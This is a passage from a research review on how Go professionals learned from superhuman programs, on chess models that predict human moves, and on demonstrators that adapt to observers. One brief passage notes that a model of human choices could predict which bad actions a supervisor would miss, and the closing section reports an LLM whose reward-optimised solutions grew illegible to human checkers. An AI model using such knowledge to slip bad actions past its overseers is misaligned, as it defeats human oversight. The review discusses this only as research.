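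The researchers also measured novelty. In each game they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 scores 50. Scores jumped after AlphaGo, even though they should drift downwards over time, because players need more moves to reach a new sequence as the record grows.

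Before strong programs arrived, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and new moves by 1.11, so new moves were only 0.09 points worse. The regression therefore found that the disadvantage of novelty had almost disappeared. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a blog post by tuesdaybornwhale that criticizes the study, misreads this as a positive correlation between novelty and quality.

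Each game has only one new move by this definition, so the extra improvement in new moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves. The paper's title also suggests that novelty caused much of the improvement, which could still be true if new moves lead players into positions that they handle better. The researchers leave open whether novelty caused the gain.

### Memorised openings

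Players could have achieved much of this improvement by memorising the programs' opening moves. To test that explanation, Shin and colleagues excluded the roughly 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the remaining moves still rose. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, even though 99 percent of games differed from every earlier recorded game by move 21. It rose too in moves played just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

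These results make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole-board sequences, but they are weaker evidence against memorising local sequences. Much of a Go opening takes place in the corners, so a player can use a memorised corner sequence on a board that nobody has seen before. For example, strong programs often invade a corner early at the point where the third lines cross, which teachers used to discourage. A player can copy that invasion and its usual follow-ups without knowing why it works. The player may also have memorised another program's top-ranked move or KataGo's second-ranked move, and neither would count as a match.

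Copying can also raise novelty. When professionals take up a new opening, the record contains few games with it, so each game soon becomes a new sequence even if both players are imitating a program. To test whether this explained the rise in novelty, the researchers added 600,000 moves from a program's games against itself to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory. The rise hardly changed. But at 60 moves a game, that is only 10,000 games, which may be a small sample of what professionals had seen while training.

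Both measures of quality so far rely on a program's evaluations. A player who had picked up KataGo's mistakes along with its good ideas would still count as improved. Game results don't have this problem, but they can't show an improvement that all players share, because win rates would stay the same.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compare players who probably learned different amounts from the new programs. They analysed 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019 and expected players under 27 to use the programs more than older players did. The younger players' moves improved more, and their win rate against older opponents rose from 53.1 to 58.5 percent. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the younger players were gaining experience while the older ones aged. With controls for rank and other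 differences, the younger players' chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points relative to older players', and the measured quality of their opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that. This is some evidence, though modest, of better results as well as more agreement with the programs.

### Seeing the moves or seeing the evaluations

AlphaGo's public games showed professionals a superhuman player's moves but not its evaluations. From October 2017, they could also use Leela Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. For any position, it listed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation.

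In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) examined whether Go professionals improved more after seeing AlphaGo's moves or after gaining access to Leela Zero. They used Leela Zero to evaluate 1.3 million moves played by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. On average, a human move lowered the chance of winning by 3.52 percentage points compared with the program's choice. This gap barely shrank in the 19 months when players had AlphaGo's moves but not Leela Zero, but it shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release.

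South Korea's military service provides a natural comparison group because it takes young men away from Go for 18 to 24 months. Serving players could enter at most about one tournament a month and had little chance to study with a program. Their moves didn't improve significantly after Leela Zero's release, except in one month, while those of players outside the military did.

The timing is good evidence that professionals learned little from AlphaGo's moves alone. It's less clear that Leela Zero's evaluations caused the later improvement. Leela Zero also let players analyze any position, including the ones they had just lost. Before that, they had to work from the games DeepMind released, such as the 60 that AlphaGo won online under the name Master and its three wins in 2017 against Ke Jie, then the strongest Chinese player. Soldiers were also cut off from colleagues who could pass on what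 they had learned, and played so few games that a small improvement would be hard to detect. To isolate the effect of evaluations, you'd need to give two groups the same program and hide the evaluations from one group.

Choi and colleagues date the improvement to an earlier release, the February 2017 update of the program Leela. Before the update, each of the first 30 moves of a game lowered a player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the best available move. This loss fell by 0.76 points after the update. The two dates conflict less than they seem to, because most of the improvement also came after Leela Zero. By their fitted trend, it was only about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the update and reached about 1.5 by the end of 2019. Master's online games had also appeared just before the update, so February 2017 is a poor date for separating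 the effect of seeing a program's moves from that of seeing its evaluations.

Practising against a computer doesn't seem to be enough for players to improve. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than professionals. They also cite research by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, which found that early chess computers helped only players weaker than the machines.

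Shin and colleagues describe what Leela Zero shows as the program's reasoning processes, which is generous, because a win rate doesn't give a reason and a list of good replies doesn't explain what they have in common. But the display does include the values of moves, which an observer of AlphaGo had to guess. The Boltzmann formula needs the value of every action, $Q_g(s,a)$, and a single move shows only which action the program rated highest. With Leela Zero, a player can look up the value of the move he would have played, as Morse does with KataGo. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network also learned more from values than from moves, probably because the values supplied more data, and people may learn more from values too.

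Go professionals used to replay a game together and argue about which move had lost it. Shin Jin-seo told an interviewer that the programs made those discussions almost meaningless, because a move that lowers the chance of winning from 60 percent to 40 is plainly an error.

### Better openings, harder middle games

Professionals have learned mostly about the early part of the game. In the Korean data, players improved mainly in their own first 50 moves, or roughly the first 100 of the game, and their later moves are no better than before. This range still extends well past any whole-board sequence a player could have memorised. Choi and colleagues find a steeper decline. Younger players improved more than older ones by an average of 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves, but by only 0.050 over the first 180. About two thirds of the 180-move total therefore comes from the first 30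 moves, and each later move contributes on average only about a tenth as much as an early one.

Choi and colleagues suggest that players have more to learn in the opening, where an almost empty board makes moves hard to evaluate. Shin and colleagues' 2021 figures are evidence against this, because the gap between people and the program is widest from each player's 31st to 60th move. Their own explanation, which seems more plausible, is that middle-game positions are too complex and too different from one another for a lesson from one game to help in the next, even when a program has evaluated every move.

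In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) study how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others in the middle game. They use KataGo to estimate who will end up owning each point, then place a stone on a random empty point and see which groups and contested areas change their prospects together. Averaging over many such stones gives a network of dependencies. Their measure, tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix, which is high when many parts of the board are strongly linked.

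In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues link the early rise to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and Crazy Stone had no effect on move quality, so they are a doubtful cause. Professionals may have been moving towards more complicated games for reasons of their own before AlphaGo sped up the change.

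High tension isn't a sign of skill either. Random moves produce the most tension for most of the game, and novices' games have more than masters'. Cerioli and colleagues argue that the tension in modern professionals' games is different, because those games resemble strong programs' games in move distance and captures. But in balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. Professionals may have learned from programs to enter complicated positions without learning to play them as well as the programs do.

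### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how far the best human player still trails the programs. He probably knows them as well as anyone. According to Yangcheng Evening News, he spends more than ten hours a day with them, and 37.5 percent of his moves match a program's suggestion, compared with an average of 28.5 percent.

Besides the advantage of a two-stone handicap, he had five hours to think, followed by 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards and couldn't calculate during his turns. He could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group. In training he had beaten programs only with a three-stone handicap.

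The headline of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* doesn't mention the handicap, so readers can't tell from it that the stronger player lost. Lantz calls two stones a slight advantage, roughly one extra move at the start, but among top players it is large. Nobody would have given Lee Sedol two stones against another professional in 2016.

Three games can't measure the gap precisely. If Shin's chance of winning each game with two stones were only 20 percent, he would still win a three-game series about one time in ten. Together with his training record, the result suggests that the best human player needs two or three stones against KataGo at this speed. It doesn't show how much of the gap people have closed since 2016, because the programs have improved as well. Measuring that would require comparing players from both periods against the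 same program.

The first game, which Shin lost, resembles the pattern in the larger studies. KataGo's third move upset his preparation, but Yangcheng Evening News reports that he made no mistakes in the opening. His lead still shrank gradually. He had hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle game, which he thought would be enough to last until the endgame. At move 90 he pushed at a slightly wrong moment, and KataGo took advantage of the mistake with its next move. Shin then had to kill a group of white stones in the centre to stay in the game, and he couldn't.

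## Chess models that predict human moves

A program such as KataGo can show a player the best move, but not whether that player could have found it. To estimate that, you need a second program that predicts what people play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) introduced Maia, which predicts the move that a chess player of a given strength will make. Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero but was trained on human games instead of self-play games. DeepMind had also trained AlphaGo's first policy network on human moves, but only as a step towards a stronger player.

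### Nine networks for nine levels of skill

The games came from Lichess, where the average rating at the time was about 1525. The researchers sorted games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1999, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each band. They tested the networks on 10,000 other games per band, leaving out each player's first five moves, which people often play from memory, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. They measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program's first choice is the move the person played.

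They gave ordinary engines the same test:

| Program | Best accuracy in any band | Band where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, search depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, search depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela Chess Zero, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

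Chess websites usually weaken an engine by limiting how far ahead it looks, which makes it easier to beat but doesn't make it play like a weaker person. Every version of Stockfish predicted strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest versions best predicted players of almost every level. But each of the nine Maia networks did best on players close to the level it had trained on. The networks are still fairly similar, since even the 1100 and 1900 versions choose the same move in 65 percent of positions.

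Maia can also predict mistakes. *Introducing Maia* (Maia Chess, 2020) reports that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. This is a problem for the Boltzmann formula, which makes two equally bad moves equally likely. If human errors followed this formula, no program could tell which of several equally bad moves a player would choose. *Introducing Maia* concludes that there is an "1100-rated style", and that weaker players don't just play good moves with more random errors mixed in.

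### Why search made the predictions worse

Maia chooses its move without AlphaZero's tree search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added ten steps of search, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A likely reason is that search corrects the mistakes the network has learned to predict. If players rated 1500 tend to overlook a certain knight fork, the network can learn to predict the losing move, but a search that looks a little further will reject it. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because searching for longer didn't lower accuracy further.

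Search can also preserve or even improve a model's accuracy at predicting human moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, a model that predicts how long a person would think about a position and searches more when that time is longer. With an average of 50 search steps per move, Allie matched 55.9 percent of human moves, compared with 55.7 percent without search. The improvement came at ratings of 2300 and above, perhaps because players at that level calculate more.

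Search made a much bigger difference to how well Allie played. Without search, Allie scored only 11 percent against players rated above 2400, even though the researchers had set it to imitate players of that strength. Move-matching accuracy counts every position equally, but a strong player can lose a game through one bad move. With the variable search, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 against opponents rated about 2500. Against players rated from 1000 to 2600, its performance differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 49 points.

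### From 51.6 to 57.1 percent

Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on 884,049 positions from fast games played on Lichess in 2022. Monroe and colleagues, whose Maia-3 network supplied the features on particular squares described earlier, compare the main models on the same positions:

| Model | Year | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (the network closest to the player's rating) | 2020 | 92 million in all | 51.6% |
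| Maia-2 | 2024 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, without search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 2024 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest main version | 2026 | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 2026 | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a language model that OpenAI didn't build to play chess, scored 53.7 percent on this test, more than Maia-2.

The margin of error for each figure is only about 0.1 points, but it doesn't cover differences in how researchers run the test. Siu and Istead (2026) reran the test in *UniMaia* and got 56.4 percent for Allie without search, 52.3 percent for Maia-2 and 50.4 percent for Maia. The order is the same, but several figures changed by more than the 0.2 points that search added to Allie's score. They also tested a strong Leela network, which matched only 41.3 percent of the moves.

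Part of the progress comes from showing the network earlier moves. The current position is nearly all a player needs to find the best move, but the moves that led to it can help predict what a particular person will do next. In 2020, giving Maia the previous six moves by each player raised its accuracy by about 3 points. The comparison by Monroe and colleagues lists Maia as using no history, which doesn't match the original paper. Maia-2's designers left the history out because they thought it had little effect, and because a model that needs only the current position can also handle puzzles.

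Monroe and colleagues tested whether earlier positions help the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3. It predicted 54.0 percent of moves correctly from the current position alone and 55.4 percent when it also had the previous seven positions. Going back 31 positions gave no further improvement. The history helped most with weaker players, probably because it reveals something about the person. For instance, someone who missed an obvious threat two moves ago may well miss it again. Making the network larger helped most with strong players, whose moves are harder to work out.

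### How the network knows who is playing

The nine original networks were trained separately, so their predictions could change erratically from one rating level to the next. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 would find the right move, players rated 1400 would blunder, and players rated 1500 would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that learns an embedding, a list of numbers, for each of 11 rating bands. For every position, the network receives one embedding for the player's rating band and one for the opponent's.

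The predictions became smoother but were still uneven. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27 percent of positions, compared with 1 percent for the original networks. Changing the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22 percent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating changed it in at most 6 percent.

Allie and Maia-3 don't use bands. They learn one embedding for a very weak player and one for a very strong player, and mix the two in proportion to the rating. For a player rated $k$, Allie uses

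$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000-k}{2500}$$

The input for a player rated 1500 is therefore 60 percent weak and 40 percent strong. Mixing the two gives every rating its own input, including ratings with few games, and the rest of the network can still respond to small changes in that input in complicated ways. But two players with the same rating get the same input, even if their styles are very different.

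### Individual players and written descriptions

*Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives each player a separate embedding. Researchers had previously retrained Maia on one player's games, but this improved its predictions only for players who had played about 5,000 games, which takes around 1,000 hours. The paper's model, Maia4All, first learns embeddings for a set of prototype players, using up to about 2,500 games for each. A second network then uses a new player's games to identify which prototypes the player most resembles. The new player's embedding starts as a mixture of those prototypes' embeddings, and further training adjusts only the new player's embedding.

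With about 20 games from each new player, Maia4All correctly predicted 53.2 percent of moves, compared with 51.5 percent for Maia-2. About 500 games raised this only to 53.7 percent, so most of the improvement came from the first 20. The second network could also use about 20 games to identify a player from 1,100 candidates with 89 percent accuracy, although it had trained on those players. People evidently have recognisable styles, but Maia4All still failed to predict nearly half of the moves after adapting to each player.

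UniMaia takes a written description, which can include the players' ratings and the name of an opening. Siu and Istead left a strong Leela network unchanged and trained an additional branch that uses the description to adjust the network's activations. When the description named an opening, UniMaia matched 71 percent of moves, compared with 62 percent for Allie, which can't take such descriptions as input. On the usual test, UniMaia scored 55.5 percent and Allie scored 56.4 percent.

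Small changes in wording can noticeably change UniMaia's predictions. For ratings far below those in its training games, the predictions also drift back towards the stronger play of the underlying Leela network, so they could overestimate what a beginner would notice.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a move is

Models like these can measure how unfamiliar an engine's move is to players of a given strength. If $P(a \mid s, r)$ is the probability that a player rated $r$ chooses move $a$ in position $s$, the surprise of the move in bits is

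$$\text{surprise}_r(a) = -\log_2 P(a \mid s, r)$$

A move that half of such players would choose scores 1 bit. Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which comes to about 13 bits.

For comparison, the moves people actually play average about 2 bits. This follows from Maia-2's perplexity of 4.07, which means that its predictions are on average about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves.

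Google's figure was a single probability for "a human". A model that takes ratings into account can also estimate how strong a player has to be before a move stops being surprising. The same bishop sacrifice might have a surprisal of 8 bits for players rated 1200 and 2 bits for players rated 2000. But Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 in a single band, and no model of this type can predict which moves a player stronger than any human would find natural.

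The small probabilities also need checking, because move-matching accuracy tests only a model's first choice. You could collect positions in which the model gives an engine's favourite move a probability of about 1 percent, and count how often players at the rating being modelled chose it. If they chose it 4 percent of the time, the model would be overstating the move's surprise by 2 bits. Checking a probability of 1 in 10,000 is much harder, since players would choose the move in only about ten of 100,000 such positions.

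A low probability also doesn't mean that people couldn't understand the move. Most of the training games are fast, and players often have a few seconds per move. Someone who would almost never play a move in those conditions might find it in a slower game, or understand it as soon as someone showed it to them.

### Choosing a move that a 1500-rated player can follow

An adviser often has several good moves to recommend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine rates three moves as nearly equal, and the player is rated 1500. Each move needs two accurate follow-ups. A human model estimates how likely she is to play the first move unaided, and then how likely she is to find both follow-ups, counting any move that is good enough:

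| Move | Chance of winning if she follows it up | Plays the first move | Finds both follow-ups | Surprise of the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 1% | 10% | 10.0 bits |
| B | 62% | 25% | 48% | 3.1 bits |
| C | 61% | 35% | 15% | 4.3 bits |

The last column combines the two before it. For move B, $0.25 \times 0.48 = 0.12$, which is 3.1 bits.

Suppose that missing a follow-up lowers her chance of winning to 40 percent. If the adviser tells her the first move and she has to find the rest herself, her chance of winning with A is

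$$0.10 \times 64 + 0.90 \times 40 = 42.4 \text{ percent}$$

The same calculation gives 50.6 percent for B and 43.2 percent for C. The adviser should recommend B, even though the engine rates A slightly higher and players at her level are more likely to choose C. Most players rated 1500 wouldn't know what to do after C, even though it looks natural. A player who could find every follow-up should choose A. The same reasoning applies to an engine that partners a weaker player, who has to follow up the engine's moves.

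The estimate for A is probably too high. The human model learned from players who chose their own moves, and the few who would play A on their own probably understand the idea behind it. Someone who plays A because an adviser told her to may be less likely to find the follow-ups than the model predicts.

### Choices without reasons

*A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. One player might retreat a bishop to prepare an attack and another because she has overlooked a better move, but Maia only predicts how likely people are to retreat the bishop.

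Accurately predicting a player's moves doesn't show what the player wants. Suppose the chess model Maia correctly predicts that a player is about to lose her queen. A program that treated the predicted move as her goal would help her lose it. We can call the move a mistake only because we know she wants to win. Outside games, a model might accurately predict that patients stop taking a drug in the second week without indicating whether they forget it or dislike its side effects. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem.

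The Maia4All paper describes its aim as learning "a flawed, human value function". This is an overstatement, because the training only adjusts the network to predict moves.

A human model could still improve goal inference by replacing the Boltzmann formula's assumption about errors with measurements of the errors people make. But Bayes' rule needs the probability of each action under every candidate goal, and Maia gives probabilities only for the mixture of goals its players had. To predict how a 1500-rated player would move if she wanted a draw, you'd need games by players who wanted a draw, or an assumption about how they would play.

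### Why accuracy has a ceiling

The same person may choose different moves on seeing the same position twice. If players at some level choose a knight move 60 percent of the time and a bishop move 40 percent of the time, no model that knows only the position and the rating can be right more than 60 percent of the time. In general, the highest possible accuracy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,r}\left[\max_a P(a \mid s, r)\right]$$

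where $P$ now stands for the true frequencies. Nobody knows this number for chess, because most positions occur only once. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and intermediate players is already close to its limit of around 50 percent. They see much more room for improvement with strong players, who are more consistent but harder to model. Knowing a player's earlier moves or personal style can raise the ceiling, because some of the variation that looks random in a group is predictable in an individual.

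*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) argues that accuracy does not measure this natural variability at all. In the example above, a model that gives the two moves 60 and 40 percent has the same 60 percent accuracy as one that gives them 99 and 1 percent, although the first is exactly right and the second is badly overconfident. The second model would assign the bishop move a surprise of 6.6 bits, when the true figure is 1.3.

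Siu and Istead also report "expected accuracy", the average probability that a model gave to the move people played. They take a higher value as a sign that the probabilities are more reliable, but an overconfident model can score higher than one whose probabilities are exactly right. Suppose people play one move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A model that gives the moves those probabilities scores 52 percent, while one that gives them 99 and 1 percent scores nearly 60. Perplexity is a better guide for measuring unfamiliarity, because a model gets the lowest perplexity when its probabilities match how often people play each move.

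### What "human-aligned" means here

Zhang and colleagues call a chess program human-aligned if nobody could distinguish its behaviour from a person's, including when it resigns and how long it thinks as well as which moves it chooses. The thinking times predicted by their program, Allie, had a correlation of 0.70 with people's. Allie resigned in 86 percent of the positions where people did and in only 0.1 percent of the others.

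In AI safety, an "aligned" system is usually one that pursues the goals its users or designers intend. Applied to Maia and Allie, the word means that a model plays like a human. A program that loses its queen just as an 1100-rated player would is aligned in this second sense, but it's a poor adviser for that player. Stockfish would give the same player excellent moves, although its play is nothing like theirs. "Human-like" would be a clearer word for the aim of Maia and Allie.

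Even that claim needs a better test, because the people who played Allie online knew it was a program. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test, in which players wouldn't know whether they faced a person or a program. Several players complained that Allie blundered late in the game and paused for a long time in positions with only one reasonable move.

Zhang and colleagues also hope that their methods will help people oversee AI systems that are more capable than they are. A model of human choices could predict which of a system's actions a supervisor would expect and which would need explaining. But the same model could also predict which bad actions the supervisor would miss, so whether it helps oversight depends on who uses it and for what.

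## Demonstrators that adapt to the learner

AlphaGo played move 37 to win, and it would have played it with nobody watching. The courier has also been driving as if nobody were watching. A demonstrator who wants an observer to understand her can make that easier by predicting what the observer will conclude from each action and using that prediction to choose what to do or say.

### Showing and doing

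The action that best achieves a goal may reveal little about the goal. In 2016 Mark Ho and colleagues had people cross a small grid where some tile colours were safe and others dangerous. Some people only had to reach the end, while others had to show a watcher which colours were safe. The second group went out of their way to step on safe colours, and a standard IRL program learned more from their paths than from the first group's.

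*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the demonstrator and learner as a person and a robot playing a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. She needn't be more skilled than the robot.

In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items in any combination while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, and makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

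Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ could be anything below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each is worthwhile whenever

$$1 + 50 \;\ge\; 92\,\max(\theta,\, 1-\theta)$$

which holds for $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554.

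This proves that expert behaviour isn't always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects an expert. But the gain here is small. If every $\theta$ is equally likely, the person departs from expert behaviour in 11 percent of cases, which raises the average total reward from 69 to about 69.3.

The difference was clearer when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a person steering a robot around a grid and then letting it continue alone from a random square. The expert demonstration goes straight to the most rewarding area and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstration is the path $\tau$ that maximises

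$$\phi(\tau) \cdot \theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

where $\theta$ is now a list of weights, $\phi(\tau)$ is the path's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ is the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with those weights. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the demonstrator will sacrifice to match the robot's expectations. In the paper's illustration, this path visits both of the rewarding areas.

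Across 500 random reward functions, the robot performed significantly better after instructive demonstrations. It learned best when it assumed the demonstrator would make some mistakes. Many reward functions predict the same path if the robot assumes a perfect demonstrator, and it learns nothing if it assumes random behaviour. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later solved larger versions of the game. In those solutions, the simulated person also teaches, and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

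### Making the goal obvious early

A robot arm reaching for one of two cups that stand side by side would normally move straight towards the one it needs, and for much of the reach an onlooker can't tell which that is. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa proposed that the arm should swing out to one side, away from the other cup. They called such a motion legible. A predictable motion, by contrast, is the one an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. The legibility of a motion that lasts for time $T$ is

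$$\frac{\int_0^T P(g \mid \text{motion up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

where $g$ is the true goal. The weight $f(t)$ is largest at the start, so a motion scores well if it leads the observer to the right goal early.

Suppose the courier is delivering to A. If she heads for the shortcut you don't know about, you will think she is going to B. If she goes left instead, the trip takes 6 minutes rather than 3, but you will be 98 percent sure she is going to A.

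The left turn shows you where the courier is going but misleads you about the roads. If you had given the shortcut a 10 percent chance of existing, you would now lower that to 0.2 percent, because a courier who knew about it would hardly ever go left. If you wanted to learn the fastest route, you are worse off than before.

### Correcting the observer's map

The courier could instead tell you about the shortcut. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the observer's model of the world. A complete explanation makes the demonstrator's plan optimal in the corrected model. The shortest complete explanation includes only the corrections needed for this.

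Their example is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so tucking in the arm looks pointless. Telling them that the robot can't make this trip with its arm out is enough to make the plan look optimal.

That explanation can stop working as the person learns more. If he finds out that the robot also has to crouch, but not that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, he will think the plan is missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also look for the shortest explanation that no further true correction can undo. In this case, it is that the robot must crouch before moving and that tucking in its arm makes it crouch.

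For the courier, suppose that the shortcut begins one minute past the fork and leads only to A. These are the results for an observer who starts at 50 percent:

| What the courier does | Minutes to A | Your probability of A after the fork | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right without explaining | 3 | 2% | 0.45 at most |
| Goes left without explaining | 6 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Tells you of the shortcut and goes right | 3 | 50% | 0.72 |
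| Tells you of the shortcut and goes left | 6 | 12% | 0.12 |

The explanation removes your false confidence in B and takes her no extra time, but you don't learn her goal until she reaches the shortcut. Combining the remedies is a mistake. Once you know about the shortcut, a left turn looks like a bad choice for either address, but worse for A, so it makes you think she is going to B.

The courier would also have to offer the explanation unprompted. If you are sure she is going to B, her right turn looks optimal on your map, so by Chakraborti and colleagues' definition there is nothing to explain at the fork. The definition covers only plans that look wrong to the observer, so it excludes a plan that looks right because the observer has assumed the wrong goal.

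They tested the method by deleting facts at random from copies of three standard planning problems. When the observer's model differed from the robot's in ten places, the shortest complete explanation needed only one to three corrections. Finding it could take almost two hours, compared with under 20 seconds when there were three differences. The tests involved no people, and people may not find the shortest explanation best. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that several explanations can be equally short and that people value some more than others.

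The method also assumes that the observer plans as well as the demonstrator once the model is correct. This is often false when the demonstrator is stronger. At move 37, for example, the commentators weren't missing a fact that AlphaGo could have given them. It could have shown them a line of play, but they would have had to judge the final position and trust that the opponent had no better replies. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest handling weaker planners by letting them consider several good plans rather than only the best one.

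An observer can be wrong about the demonstrator's abilities as well as about the roads. Lee and colleagues' shopping robot earns an extra reward when the person's beliefs about what the robot can pick up become more accurate. In their model, the robot can fail at a task on purpose to show that it can't do it. They suggest that a real robot could act out its limitation instead of dropping something.

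### Chess engines with weaker partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether a strong engine can adapt to a weaker partner. Each team had a strong senior engine and a junior, usually the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100. The opposing senior was always a version of Leela that they estimate plays at about 3050. The teams played two kinds of game:

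- In tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior makes it. They can't consult each other.
- In hand and brain, the senior chooses which type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the junior chooses the move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays the brain, he often prefers a second-best move that suits his partner.

The researchers built three kinds of senior. Tree adds AlphaZero's search to Maia, so it looks ahead through moves that a player rated 1100 might make. Expector uses models of the other players to average over what they might do next, and picks the move, or the type of piece, with the best expected result. Attuned is Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams like these. Each score counts a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

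| Senior engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The last column uses the tag-team versions of Expector and Attuned. All three engines lost heavily to Leela when they played alone, but beat it when they had a weak partner. Being weaker than Leela and more like the partner doesn't explain these wins, because Maia itself did terribly as the senior.

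In tag team, each of Expector's own moves lowered its chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its junior's moves lowered that chance by an average of only 3.37 points each, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior.

This gap comes partly from making the opposing junior play worse. A version of Expector that only tried to make the opposing junior err scored 62.5 percent, while one that only helped its own partner scored 57 percent. In hand and brain, Tree was the most successful engine even though its choices made its partner's moves slightly worse on average. When it steered its partner to a different piece, its opponents made larger mistakes on the next move than they did after Leela's corrections. The same model of a weak player can therefore help an engine support a partner and exploit an opponent, and exploitation accounts for much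 of these results.

The engines' results also depended on having the right model of the partner. When Expector was built for partners rated 1100 but played with partners rated 1900, its scores fell to 53 percent in tag team and 45.5 percent in hand and brain. But engines built for partners rated 1900 still beat Leela when paired with the weaker version of Maia. Hamade and colleagues suggest that the engines built for weaker partners take more risks to set traps, which backfires when the opposing junior avoids them. Expector also scored only 44 percent with juniors that were copies of Stockfish weakened to the level of Maia 1100, so the partner's strength isn't all that matters.

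In a test with models of 23 individual players, Expector used the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3 percent, and it clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 models. The experiments used no human partners. Future experiments could model the partner with the more accurate Maia-3 from Monroe and colleagues, but only games with people would establish whether Expector helps human partners too.

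### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a similar trade-off at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using language models from the GPT-4 family. They first trained a model on grade-school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its written solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate as training continued.

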